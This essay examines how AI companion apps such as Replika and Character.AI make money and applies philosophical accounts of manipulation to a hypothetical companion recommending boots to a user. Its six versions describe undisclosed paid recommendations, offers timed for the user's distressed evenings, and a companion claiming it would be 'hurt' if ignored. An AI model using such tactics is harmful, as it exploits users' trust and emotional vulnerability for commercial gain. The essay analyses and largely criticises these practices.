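# The ethics of selling through intimacy: care, manipulation and consent in AI companions

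## AI companions and how they make money

An AI companion is a conversational AI product built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with its user, rather than a task. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, are two of the best known. People talk to the characters on these services for friendship, romance, role-play or help getting through a difficult day. Most companions belong to companies that need revenue, so the people who confide in a character are also its maker's customers. The ethical debate is about the commercial influence that results, meaning any attempt, made for someone's profit, to change what a person buys, pays for or keeps using.

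### How a companion works

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), an entry on the advertising news site PPC Land, describes three layers that developers add to the model. The first is a persona definition, which gives the character a first name, a temperament and a way of talking. The second is a memory store, which keeps what the user said in earlier sessions. The software feeds the relevant parts back into the model before it writes a reply, so a character can ask on Thursday about an interview the user was dreading on Monday. The third is a set of human-like cues. Documents from a Texas court case in December 2024 list the ones Character.AI uses: typing indicators, pauses that imitate a person composing a message, an occasional "um" or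 "uh", and a voice with tone and inflection. These cues make it easier to mistake a reply for a person's without adding anything to its content.

Two American states have laws that define AI companions. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, defines them by capability, as systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many interactions. New York's statute, in force since November 2025, looks instead at conduct and covers systems that keep information between sessions to personalise their replies, ask about the user's feelings unprompted, and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exempt customer-service bots and systems that companies market for efficiency or technical help, so they probably don't cover most general assistants.

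People also confide in software that wasn't built as a companion. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program whose DOCTOR script rephrased users' sentences as questions, as a psychotherapist might. Users told it private things, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Ruchica S (2026), in *Always There. Yours for a Subscription*, describes SnehAI, an Indian health-education chatbot that exchanged 8.2 million messages with its users over five months. Almost half of users' messages contained deeply personal questions, many of them about sex and reproductive health, and researchers found that users treated the chatbot as a trusted friend and mentor. OpenAI counts on similar trust. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a spokesperson on "the trust people place in ChatGPT for important and personal tasks". The ethical questions about companions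 therefore partly apply to assistants, which have a much larger market.

### Who pays

The market figures in circulation come from Appfigures, an app-data firm that gave them to the news site TechCrunch in August 2025; Rijo repeats them. Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue, 128 of them new that year. By July 2025 users had downloaded companion apps about 220 million times and spent $221 million on them, roughly a dollar per download. They spent $82 million of that in the first half of 2025, 64 percent more than a year before. The top 10 percent of apps took 89 percent of the revenue. Romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, about twice what the whole category earned in the first half of 2025, if the two counts use the same definition of the category.

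Few users pay anything. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, put the share with a subscription below 5 percent in July 2026. Character.AI's finances also suggest a low share. The company went bankrupt in October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to set out its finances under oath. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that he declared about 12 million monthly users, and $2.8 million in subscription revenue in August 2026. At $9.99 a month, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3 percent of users, though discounts and regional prices would shift the number a little. The company also pays for the computing power that everyone else uses, and it earns nothing from them unless it finds another source of revenue.

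### Four sources of revenue

A company that sells subscriptions wants its users to upgrade and not to cancel. There is nothing sinister in this, and gyms want the same, but a companion app also has a character whom the user would miss. Character.AI's monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, which the declaration attributes to "increased marketing and other efforts".

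Some paid extras are part of the relationship itself. In its documentation, Replika offers Ultra subscribers "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection", as Ruchica S reports, and it also charges for relationship status, voice messages and background calls. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* lists voice calls with characters among Character.AI's premium features. A company that charges for closeness has a reason to leave free users wanting more of it. From here on, "selling the relationship" means getting a user to stay longer, upgrade or buy extras within the relationship.

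Advertisers pay a companion company for its users' attention, and pay more readily if that attention leads to purchases, so the company gains both from longer conversations and from any influence over what users buy. Character.AI began to show ads in mid-2025. Its users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service, according to Adams. Monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of the company's income, but Character.AI was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. When a companion promotes another company's goods and that company pays for the promotion, the companion is "selling for a third party".

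Personal data is the least visible source of revenue, and it mostly makes money through the other sources. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, note that OpenAI matches ads to the context of a conversation and that Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. Each disclosure improves the targeting, which gives a company a reason to keep the user confiding. In a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026), four participants examined an imaginary free chatbot funded by ads based on intimate disclosures. They pictured users who mention a gambling problem getting casino promotions, and users in debt being steered towards predatory loans. The scenario is hypothetical and the group tiny, so the exercise is evidence about incentives, not about what any company does.

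The conversations are also an asset, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. When the company filed on 12 October 2026, it assured users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information. A month later a newly formed Delaware company, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million for the chats, the AI models, the app and the accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). The deal needed a court order to move the chats without asking users again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Smirks and Pangs has since won the auction with a higher bid, which Character.AI values at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's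 *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million, and reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators are pushing back. A judge is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer. It says that chats move with the platform so that people can continue with their characters, and that the accounts of under-18s are not transferred. This defence is partly fair, since many users would be more upset to lose their character than to see it change owners. But users confided in a service run by one company, and a different company will hold the record of what they said.

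### Why advertising and subscriptions go together

Ji and colleagues show mathematically why a company may prefer to combine subscriptions with advertising rather than serve only subscribers. In their model, a single chatbot platform sets the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, represented by a number θ between 0 and 1 that the platform cannot observe. If a cheap plan is good enough, some people who would have paid for an expensive one will choose it instead, so serving consumers who value quality less reduces revenue from those who value it more. The model accounts for this loss with a "virtual value", θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), where F is the distribution of consumers and f its density. If consumers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of them, so a platform that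 relies on subscriptions alone offers those people nothing useful.

Advertising lets a platform earn money from people who would never pay for a subscription. Some of them gain a service they would otherwise lack, which is the best argument for ads in chatbots. Other users are worse off. The middle plans are worse than they would be under pure subscription, and because this makes them a poorer alternative to the premium plan, the platform can charge premium subscribers more for the same ad-free service.

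The model covers chatbot platforms in general and rests more on assumptions than on tests, but one of its assumptions matters more for companions. Ji and colleagues assume that advertising lowers the value of a service, partly because users trust it less and partly because they hold back information. Someone who holds back from a spreadsheet assistant gets a slightly worse spreadsheet, but someone who holds back from a companion loses most of what it was for. A company that puts ads in a companion therefore has a strong interest in keeping them from feeling like ads.

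### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertising alongside AI answers was largely speculation until 2025. In May of that year, Google put ads on desktop into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and by December it had extended them to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations by language models. OpenAI announced its own ads in January 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) attributed the decision to the enormous cost of running the models. The ads would appear beneath answers for free users and subscribers to Go, the $8 plan, and the test began in the United States on 9 February. In Axios's example, someone who asks for recipe ideas might see an ad for a grocery delivery service under the reply. OpenAI says the ads do not influence the reply itself.

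ChatGPT's advertising business reportedly reached an annualised $100 million within six weeks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion by 31 August, with tens of thousands of advertisers and more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the latest figures from OpenAI's finance chief, which are $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. An annualised rate projects recent sales over a full year, so a figure taken just after one of the busiest shopping days may well not last. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion for the third quarter, or $40 billion a year at that rate. Advertising at $1 billion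 a year would be 2.5 percent of that, compared with 47 percent at Character.AI.

*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that ads appeared in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses in June. The count comes from Evertune, which sells marketing software, and covers only twelve categories of prompt. In early academic research, Emma Lurie and three colleagues set up 91 simulated accounts to see who gets ads. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to get them.

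A smaller business is placing ads inside chatbots that other companies run, and Rijo's entry on companions names three firms involved. Kontext raised $10 million for this in April 2025. PubMatic opened Kontext's ad space to automated buying that December, and Taboola offered its advertising system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. A companion app with a few thousand users and no sales staff can now carry ads if its developer signs up. The scale of this business is uncertain. The research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80 percent of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads beside AI content, outside the chat.

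Among AI companions, Character.AI is the documented case of third-party promotion. PYMNTS reports that it has sold ads for brands such as Yelp and Webtoon. Replika's documented practice is selling the relationship through its paid plans. Replika could carry outside promotion, as could nearly any companion with a memory and many users who do not pay, but that is only a possibility. An ad in an app is still quite different from a character recommending the product.

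### Intimate advertising

In November 2025, James Muldoon, a researcher who has spoken with hundreds of companion users, called that further step "intimate advertising" in Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation*. He uses the term for companies drawing on what a companion has learned about a person, and on the person's relationship with it, to advertise other companies' products. Social media companies had to guess what people wanted from scattered clicks, but a companion has their worries and secrets in their own words. Many users also think of it as caring and impartial. Muldoon imagines an AI friend that recommends new hiking boots and includes a link when the user is most emotionally primed to buy.

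He wrote this as a warning about what companies could do, before ChatGPT carried any ads. His broader forecast, that no emotionally attuned AI would stay free of advertising at global scale, looks more plausible now than it did then. The boots example is still hypothetical, which makes it useful for testing whether changing a detail changes the verdict.

A hypothetical user, Mara, has talked to the same companion most evenings for a year. Its memory includes her hobbies (mainly hiking), the weeks when work wore her down, and her favorite brand of boots. It could send her a link to a pair on a Saturday while she plans a walk, or at one in the morning after she has written that she cannot face the next day. The boots may be good, and she may need them, but the example leaves open who profits if she buys them and how much she knows about that. When would the companion's recommendation be legitimate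 persuasion rather than manipulation?

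## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons that she can weigh for herself. Coercion, such as a robber's threat, leaves her no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is neither, and people who call something manipulation are normally criticising it. Coercion hardly comes into Mara's case, since nobody forces her to buy boots. It is harder to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

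People call a wide range of tactics manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten, including charming someone, exaggerating the merits of a choice, nagging, stirring up a fear and sulking until the other person gives in. A definition has to cover most of these without also counting ordinary advice, affection and salesmanship as manipulation. Philosophers began looking for one fairly recently. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the subject to the 1970s and finds only a few before the 2000s.

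### Why "non-rational influence" is too broad

The simplest proposal is that manipulation is any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. Lawrence Stern described it as bypassing or subverting a person's rational capacities, and Cohen thinks this is still the most popular account. Taken literally, "bypassing" covers very little. It would include a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without noticing the message, if such adverts worked, but not a guilt trip, because the victim keeps thinking.

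If manipulation means any influence that doesn't work through rational argument, the term covers far too much. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works through disgust and fear and may tell a smoker nothing new, but few people would call it manipulative. Someone who dresses well for a date hopes to make a good impression, even though one evening's outfit is poor evidence of what a person is like from day to day. That isn't normally manipulation either. Cohen adds that "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the delivery. Delivery is not an argument, so this definition would make all speech manipulative. An AI companion's warm tone is therefore not proof that it manipulates anyone.

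Defining reason more broadly helps somewhat, because emotions can fit the facts. Noggle (1996) points out in *Manipulative Actions* that emotions direct attention, as fear does when a tornado is coming. A speaker may describe starving children vividly so that her listener gives their suffering the weight she thinks it deserves. She appeals to his feelings without manipulating him. But once fitting emotions count as reasons, somebody still has to say which emotional appeals are fitting, and that is nearly the question the definition was meant to answer.

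### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". An influence is hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation more narrowly, as using information technology to covertly influence another person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

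The view that manipulation is hidden influence works best for influences that depend on going unnoticed. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 percent survival rate than if she mentions a 10 percent death rate, and a patient who noticed the effect could correct for it. Some philosophers think the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, rather than the influence itself. Othello knows that Iago is talking to him about his wife, Desdemona, but he thinks Iago is his friend. Both versions fit commercial software fairly well, since users see a message but rarely know why they received it.

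Open manipulation is the main problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a father who wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to Brazil and save her money. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, feel guilty anyway and cancel. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing either. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reports Susser and colleagues' reply that open influence is really persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or else coercion. But Janice's father neither convinces her nor leaves her without a choice. Most people would say that he manipulated her, and a definition that excludes such an ordinary case is too narrow.

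### Trickery

Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones the person attends to should be relevant. Desires should follow the person's own view of what they have most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings, whether or not they do it secretly.

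One of his cases shows how someone can manipulate with true information. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of this because an anxious Jill is easier to bully into visiting his family. The threat to her job may be real and her fear reasonable, but Jack makes her dwell on it while they make an unrelated decision.

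Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This describes a dishonest sales pitch well, but it doesn't cover Barnhill's example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house so that buyers will like the smell, because the homeowner offers no reasons at all. Barnhill compares her with a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window to draw in passers-by. The baker doesn't manipulate anyone, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy them, though a poor reason to buy a house.

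Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account. In her version, the manipulator must succeed, must act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions (slipping someone a drug doesn't count), and must do more than lie or intimidate. The person influenced must also fall short of the ideals in a way that typically isn't in her interest, or isn't likely to be in the circumstances. Because of this last condition, appealing to someone's self-interest, even excessive self-interest, doesn't count as manipulation. But a manipulated person can still benefit, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine.

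In Noggle's 1996 account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals for belief, desire and emotion, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it to be false. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes in his own pitch doesn't manipulate, though he doubts that many such advertisers exist. Werner gives the extreme case of Egon, who is convinced that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal whenever they serve his interests. Egon constantly plays on people's feelings but never leads anyone astray by his own standards, so the account implies that he never manipulates. A company that had persuaded itself that its users are always better off buying could use the same excuse. This seems to be the most damaging objection to the account, at least where money is involved.

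### Pressure and mistakes

Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him, but manipulation can also work through pressure, as nagging does. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants a better relationship with the doctor. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. According to Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

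Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Pressure may not always be manipulative, either. If a friend keeps giving you sound arguments for changing jobs after you have asked him to stop, he is pestering you, which is pressure but not manipulation.

Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition fits most of the familiar tactics, but it doesn't explain why such different things share a name. In his later book, *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to explain this by arguing that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gets the victim to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure gets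 her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, a mother who has decided that her son doesn't need a phone might buy one on the tenth day of his nagging, while still thinking that it's the wrong thing to do.

This joins the two halves elegantly and fits the nagging child perfectly, but it fits the doctor less well. His patient might reasonably decide that it is worth taking a course of tablets to stay on good terms with the only doctor in town. The patient would be making no mistake, and the doctor would still have manipulated him. Noggle could answer that this is a different kind of influence, or that the patient has misjudged something after all. But pressure often works by changing what is worth doing, and people who give in to it are not always weak-willed.

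### Misused agency and indifference to reasons

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account starts from the fact that manipulators usually need their victims to think. Janice's father could not have guilted a daughter who didn't care about her parents, or who never revised her plans in light of what she cared about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Renzo's view that a manipulator exploits a person's capacity to act on reasons to undermine her efforts to respond to them properly. He intends her either to fail to do what she has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters in commerce because someone can buy exactly what she needs and still have been manipulated.

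Renzo's account leaves unclear whether "reasons" means moral reasons, reasons of self-interest, the reasons a person recognises, or those she would recognise if she knew more. Moti Gorin's best-known case raises a different difficulty. James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James surely manipulated Jacques, but it is hard to see where he interfered with Jacques's reasoning, because Jacques followed good arguments to their conclusion.

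Gorin deals with this by looking at motives. He defines influence as manipulative if the influencer believes the other person has good reasons to act but isn't motivated by those reasons himself. That definition covers James, but it also covers almost everyone who sells anything, including a shop assistant who gives excellent advice and works on commission.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks a narrower question, which is why the influencer chose his method. A manipulator picks whatever works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person her reasons for acting. To avoid manipulating, an influencer must meet two conditions. The first is that he would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons for the action, and the second is that the method he chose would reveal them. Read literally, the second would also count an honest explanation as manipulation if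 the listener fails to follow it. The first condition matters more, and when Klenk (2022) restates the account in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

Because indifference can take many forms, the account covers trickery, pressure and the cynical use of good arguments. Klenk counts it as manipulation when a politician wins office with sound arguments for protecting the environment but cares nothing about the environment. He clears a marketer whose poster sets out the real benefits of a new medicine, even if the marketer has no interest in the lives of the people who pass it. But the marketer may be manipulating people too, depending on what the marketer would have done if the facts had not sold the medicine, and an outsider can seldom know that.

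Klenk's account has trouble with small kindnesses. A pat on the shoulder encourages a colleague, but nobody chooses it to reveal reasons, so it seems to count as manipulation. He can reply that feelings sometimes help people to recognise reasons, which would exempt some of these cases. He also accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate without doing anything wrong. But if manipulation is so common and so often innocent, calling something manipulative is a much weaker criticism, and picking out the objectionable cases requires a second test.

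### Resemblance instead of definition

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, concludes that manipulation cannot be defined and treats it as a cluster concept, which people apply on the strength of several features, none of them necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these features: the manipulator means to operate the other person like a mechanism, gets inside her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, hides what he is doing, produces effects that she doesn't want, and departs from what people expect in that situation. There is no sharp boundary, but a case comes closer to clear manipulation the more of these features it has and the more strongly it has them.

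The best argument for this view is a pair of stories. In the first, David hopes to see Dina's friend at a party, and the friend is more likely to come if Dina does. Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her about useful people she could meet there. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. In the second story, Dina is attracted to David, and he approaches her with the same advice for the same reason, which Cohen does consider manipulation. David's advice is equally good in both stories, and his motive is equally hidden. The stories differ in who began the conversation and how much an approach from David would mean to Dina, and no definition mentions either.

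Counterexamples can't refute a view that doesn't define manipulation, such as Cohen's, which is both a strength and a weakness. Barnhill finds the idea tempting and jokes that she will adopt it once her audience has raised seventeen counterexamples to her own account. Cohen provides a list of features, but anyone using it to decide whether a new kind of selling is manipulative must judge how much each feature matters. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with commentaries by four other philosophers planned for March 2027.

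### The boots example in six versions

Every version below involves Mara and the same boots, which suit her. In the first five, people at the company chose the wording, timing and commercial terms, so there are human intentions for the accounts to apply to.

1. Mara asks which boots to buy. The companion names the pair that suits her and explains why. Nobody pays for the recommendation.
2. Mara asks, and the companion names the same pair. The maker pays for this, and a clear label tells her so.
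3. Mara asks, and the maker pays, but the company discloses nothing. The boots still suit her.
4. The company discloses the payment but times the offer for Mara's most distressed evening, because it expects her to be readiest to buy then.
5. The company discloses the payment and chooses an ordinary afternoon, but the companion adds that it would be hurt if she ignored the suggestion.
6. A system trained on sales figures arrived at the timing and the wording without anyone choosing them.

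None of these philosophers has written about Mara, so the verdicts in the table are inferred from their accounts. "Yes" means the company manipulates her.

| Account | 1. Unpaid advice | 2. Paid and labelled | 3. Paid and undisclosed | 4. Timed for distress | 5. "Hurt" if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the reason for the timing stays hidden | No, if she sees what is going on |
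| Trickery | No | No | Yes, if the company thinks the payment is relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | No | Not clearly | Yes |
| Inducing mistakes | No | No | Yes, if she misjudges the advice as a result | Yes | Yes |
| Turning agency against itself | No | No | Yes, if the silence aims at trust she would otherwise withhold | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Depends on why the company chose the pitch | Probably | Yes | Yes |
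| Resemblance to clear cases | No | Very little | Borderline | Strong | Strong |

**Version 2** is the hardest to judge by Klenk's account. If the company describes what is good about the boots, and would have dropped the pitch had there been nothing good to describe, it resembles the marketer with the poster. If it would have used any words that sold boots, it resembles the cynical politician, even though Mara reads the same message. Gorin would be stricter, since the company's motive is the fee. Everyone else can accept version 2 if Mara notices and understands the label; otherwise, it becomes version 3.

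The accounts differ most on **Version 3**. The boots are right for Mara, everything the companion tells her about them is true, and nobody pressures her, so a pressure account gives no grounds for objection. She can see the recommendation but not the interest behind it. Noggle's account includes deliberate omissions, and one of his examples is a charity appeal that doesn't mention how much of the money goes on overheads and large salaries.

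The company may argue that the fee is irrelevant because it would have named the same boots anyway. If it sincerely believes this, it doesn't manipulate Mara by the 1996 standard. But it would then have little reason to keep quiet about the fee. It most likely keeps quiet because it expects her to trust the advice less once she knows, which means it does think the fee is relevant. On Renzo's account, too, Mara may be buying the right boots for the wrong reason, that a friend with nothing to gain suggested them.

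Cohen's two stories support different verdicts on version 3. Mara asked, as Dina did in the innocent story. But a suggestion means more to her from a companion she has confided in for a year than from a stranger, and that was part of what made the second story manipulative. If the companion had brought up boots itself, version 3 would be much closer to a clear case of manipulation.

In **version 4**, the company can't excuse its timing by pointing out that it disclosed the payment and that a message has to arrive at some hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't cause Mara's distress. In one of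 Noggle's original cases of manipulation, Satan tempts Christ in the wilderness. Christ was already hungry from fasting, but Satan reminded him of his hunger and told him that he could turn the stones into bread.

Mara can see from the label who profits, but not why the offer came tonight, so some of the influence is still hidden. If a second label explained the timing, the offer would no longer count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, even though reading the label would not make Mara any calmer. It would still count as manipulation under the accounts based on trickery, mistakes or indifference. It is unclear whether it counts under the pressure account, because nothing unpleasant happens if she says no, and Rudinow's phrase about playing on a weakness fits the case better.

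An innocent offer can look much like version 4. A companion might suggest a walk on a bad evening because it would do Mara good, and her mood would then be a fitting reason for the suggestion. Her mood is harder to defend as a reason to offer her boots, which she can't wear until they arrive. The company chose that evening because it expected her to be easier to sell to, and that makes the timing manipulative.

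**Version 5** most resembles the case of the doctor who would be upset. The hidden-influence account has trouble with it for the same reason as with Janice's father: Mara may see perfectly well what the sentence is for and still feel bad about ignoring it. Something may still be hidden if she believes the companion has feelings and its designers don't believe that. By Noggle's standard, they would then be deceiving her outright.

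But the verdict doesn't depend on whether companions have feelings. In another of his cases, Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food, although it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant. His disappointment may be real, but he manipulates her by trying to make it count for more than it should. Similarly, a companion's hurt, real or not, has no bearing on which boots Mara should wear. The verdict is the same under Noggle's newer account, for either of two reasons. Mara may buy the boots while thinking that she shouldn't (akrasia), or she may buy them to spare feelings that the company has given her no good reason to believe in.

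Nearly all the accounts therefore agree about four of the five versions. The company manipulates Mara in versions 4 and 5, but not in version 1, nor in version 2 if the label works and the pitch is honest. Describing manipulation as pressure leaves out version 4, but most people who describe it that way never claimed to cover every case, so the omission is little reason to doubt that version 4 is manipulation. Those who insist that manipulation must be hidden have to call version 5 persuasion or coercion, and it isn't a good example of either. Someone can therefore object to versions 4 and 5 without first settling what manipulation is.

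Payment alone doesn't determine whether a recommendation is manipulative. Version 2 is paid and mostly acceptable, while version 5 would be just as manipulative if the boot maker paid nothing and the company only wanted Mara to follow the companion's suggestions more often. The quality of the boots doesn't determine it either, since they suit her in every version.

**Version 6** has no column. Mara could receive exactly the same messages as in versions 4 and 5, at the same hour. But nobody meant her to misjudge anything, and most of the accounts define manipulation by what an influencer intends, believes or cares about. Klenk argues that people can be manipulated by technology even if it has no intentions, so the lack of intent doesn't by itself clear the company.

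## Why manipulation is wrong, and what a close relationship changes

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and few people would want him to stop. On one common view, manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, which means that something always counts against it but can be outweighed, for instance by the need to save a city. On another view, it is only presumptively wrong, so in some cases, such as a feint in a football match, nothing counts against it. Both views leave open what counts against manipulation in the other cases.

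Version 3 of the boots example, in which the company hides the boot maker's payment, is a hard test for any answer because little else goes wrong. Mara likes the boots and would buy them again, so any complaint she has must be about something other than the boots.

### What Mara could complain about

Manipulation often harms people, which makes it worse, but harm cannot explain why it is wrong in Mara's case, because she has lost nothing. Hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only because of harm, since that view would excuse manipulating people for their own good.

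Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives a welfare argument against manipulation that doesn't require every manipulated person to end up worse off. Manipulators displace people's own choices, and people usually know more than outsiders do about what is good for them. But after a year, the companion software has a detailed record of Mara's habits and can draw on far more information about boots than she has. The argument then has to rest on the company's financial interest rather than its ignorance, because the maker that pays it most won't always make the boots that suit the user. This is a good reason to object to undisclosed fees as a practice, but it doesn't show that the company wronged Mara when the boots were right for her.

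Sunstein's other argument, drawn from Immanuel Kant's ethics, is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their lives by their own reasons. This fits Mara's case better, since the company withheld a fact she would have wanted to weigh. But manipulation can also serve autonomy. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and when she wavers, a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Tonya ends up with more control over her life, but something still counts against what the friend did, because it would have been better to help her another way. A defender of autonomy can reply that Tonya loses a little autonomy now and gains more later. Mara's loss, if it is a loss at all, would also be small and temporary.

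Another explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as a device. Claudia Mills writes that the manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves him as well as a good one. For Renzo, the manipulator uses the victim's own reasoning for his own ends, as the company does when it lets Mara assume that her adviser has nothing to gain. An advantage of this account is that Mara can have a complaint even if she isn't harmed. But every seller profits from buyers' reasoning. An honest shop assistant differs because the customer can see the arrangement and go along with it, so the account also needs to explain what the buyer has accepted.

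Robert Noggle has recently argued that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. Mara was mistaken about why she was getting this advice, but the mistake did her no harm. If she had bought the same boots because she misread an old review, her mistake would have been at least as large, but nobody would have wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar worry, that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and a mistake is not a violation.

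Sophie Gibert instead argues, in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right that the person has against interference. She supports this with cases in which one person makes another's reasoning worse but, she thinks, does nothing wrong. Parmer describes several of them in an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters seem cheap. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charming and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until the opponent takes a foolish shot.

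To condemn the company's silence, Gibert has to find a right that it infringed, and one of her own cases suggests the right not to be misled. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. The companion's advice to Mara is also true, and the company's silence also leaves her believing something false. A right to privacy would help less, because Gibert's example of a violation is a negotiator who brings up sensitive information to shame an opponent, rather than merely flattering him. That applies more to an offer timed for Mara's worst evening than to advice she asked for.

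Parmer objects that Gibert assumes a right not to be misled while denying a right against manipulation, without a general theory of which rights exist. He also thinks she has to explain why people who complain of manipulation are so often wrong about what they are complaining of. Parmer thinks manipulation is wrong by default, as punching someone is, but that conventions can exempt it, as the rules of boxing exempt punches. People who join a game or a hard negotiation give up their complaint about being manipulated but keep any others. He adds that many of the cases Gibert treats as innocent are less innocent than she supposes, since sports penalise some gamesmanship and judges can exclude evidence that would mislead a jury.

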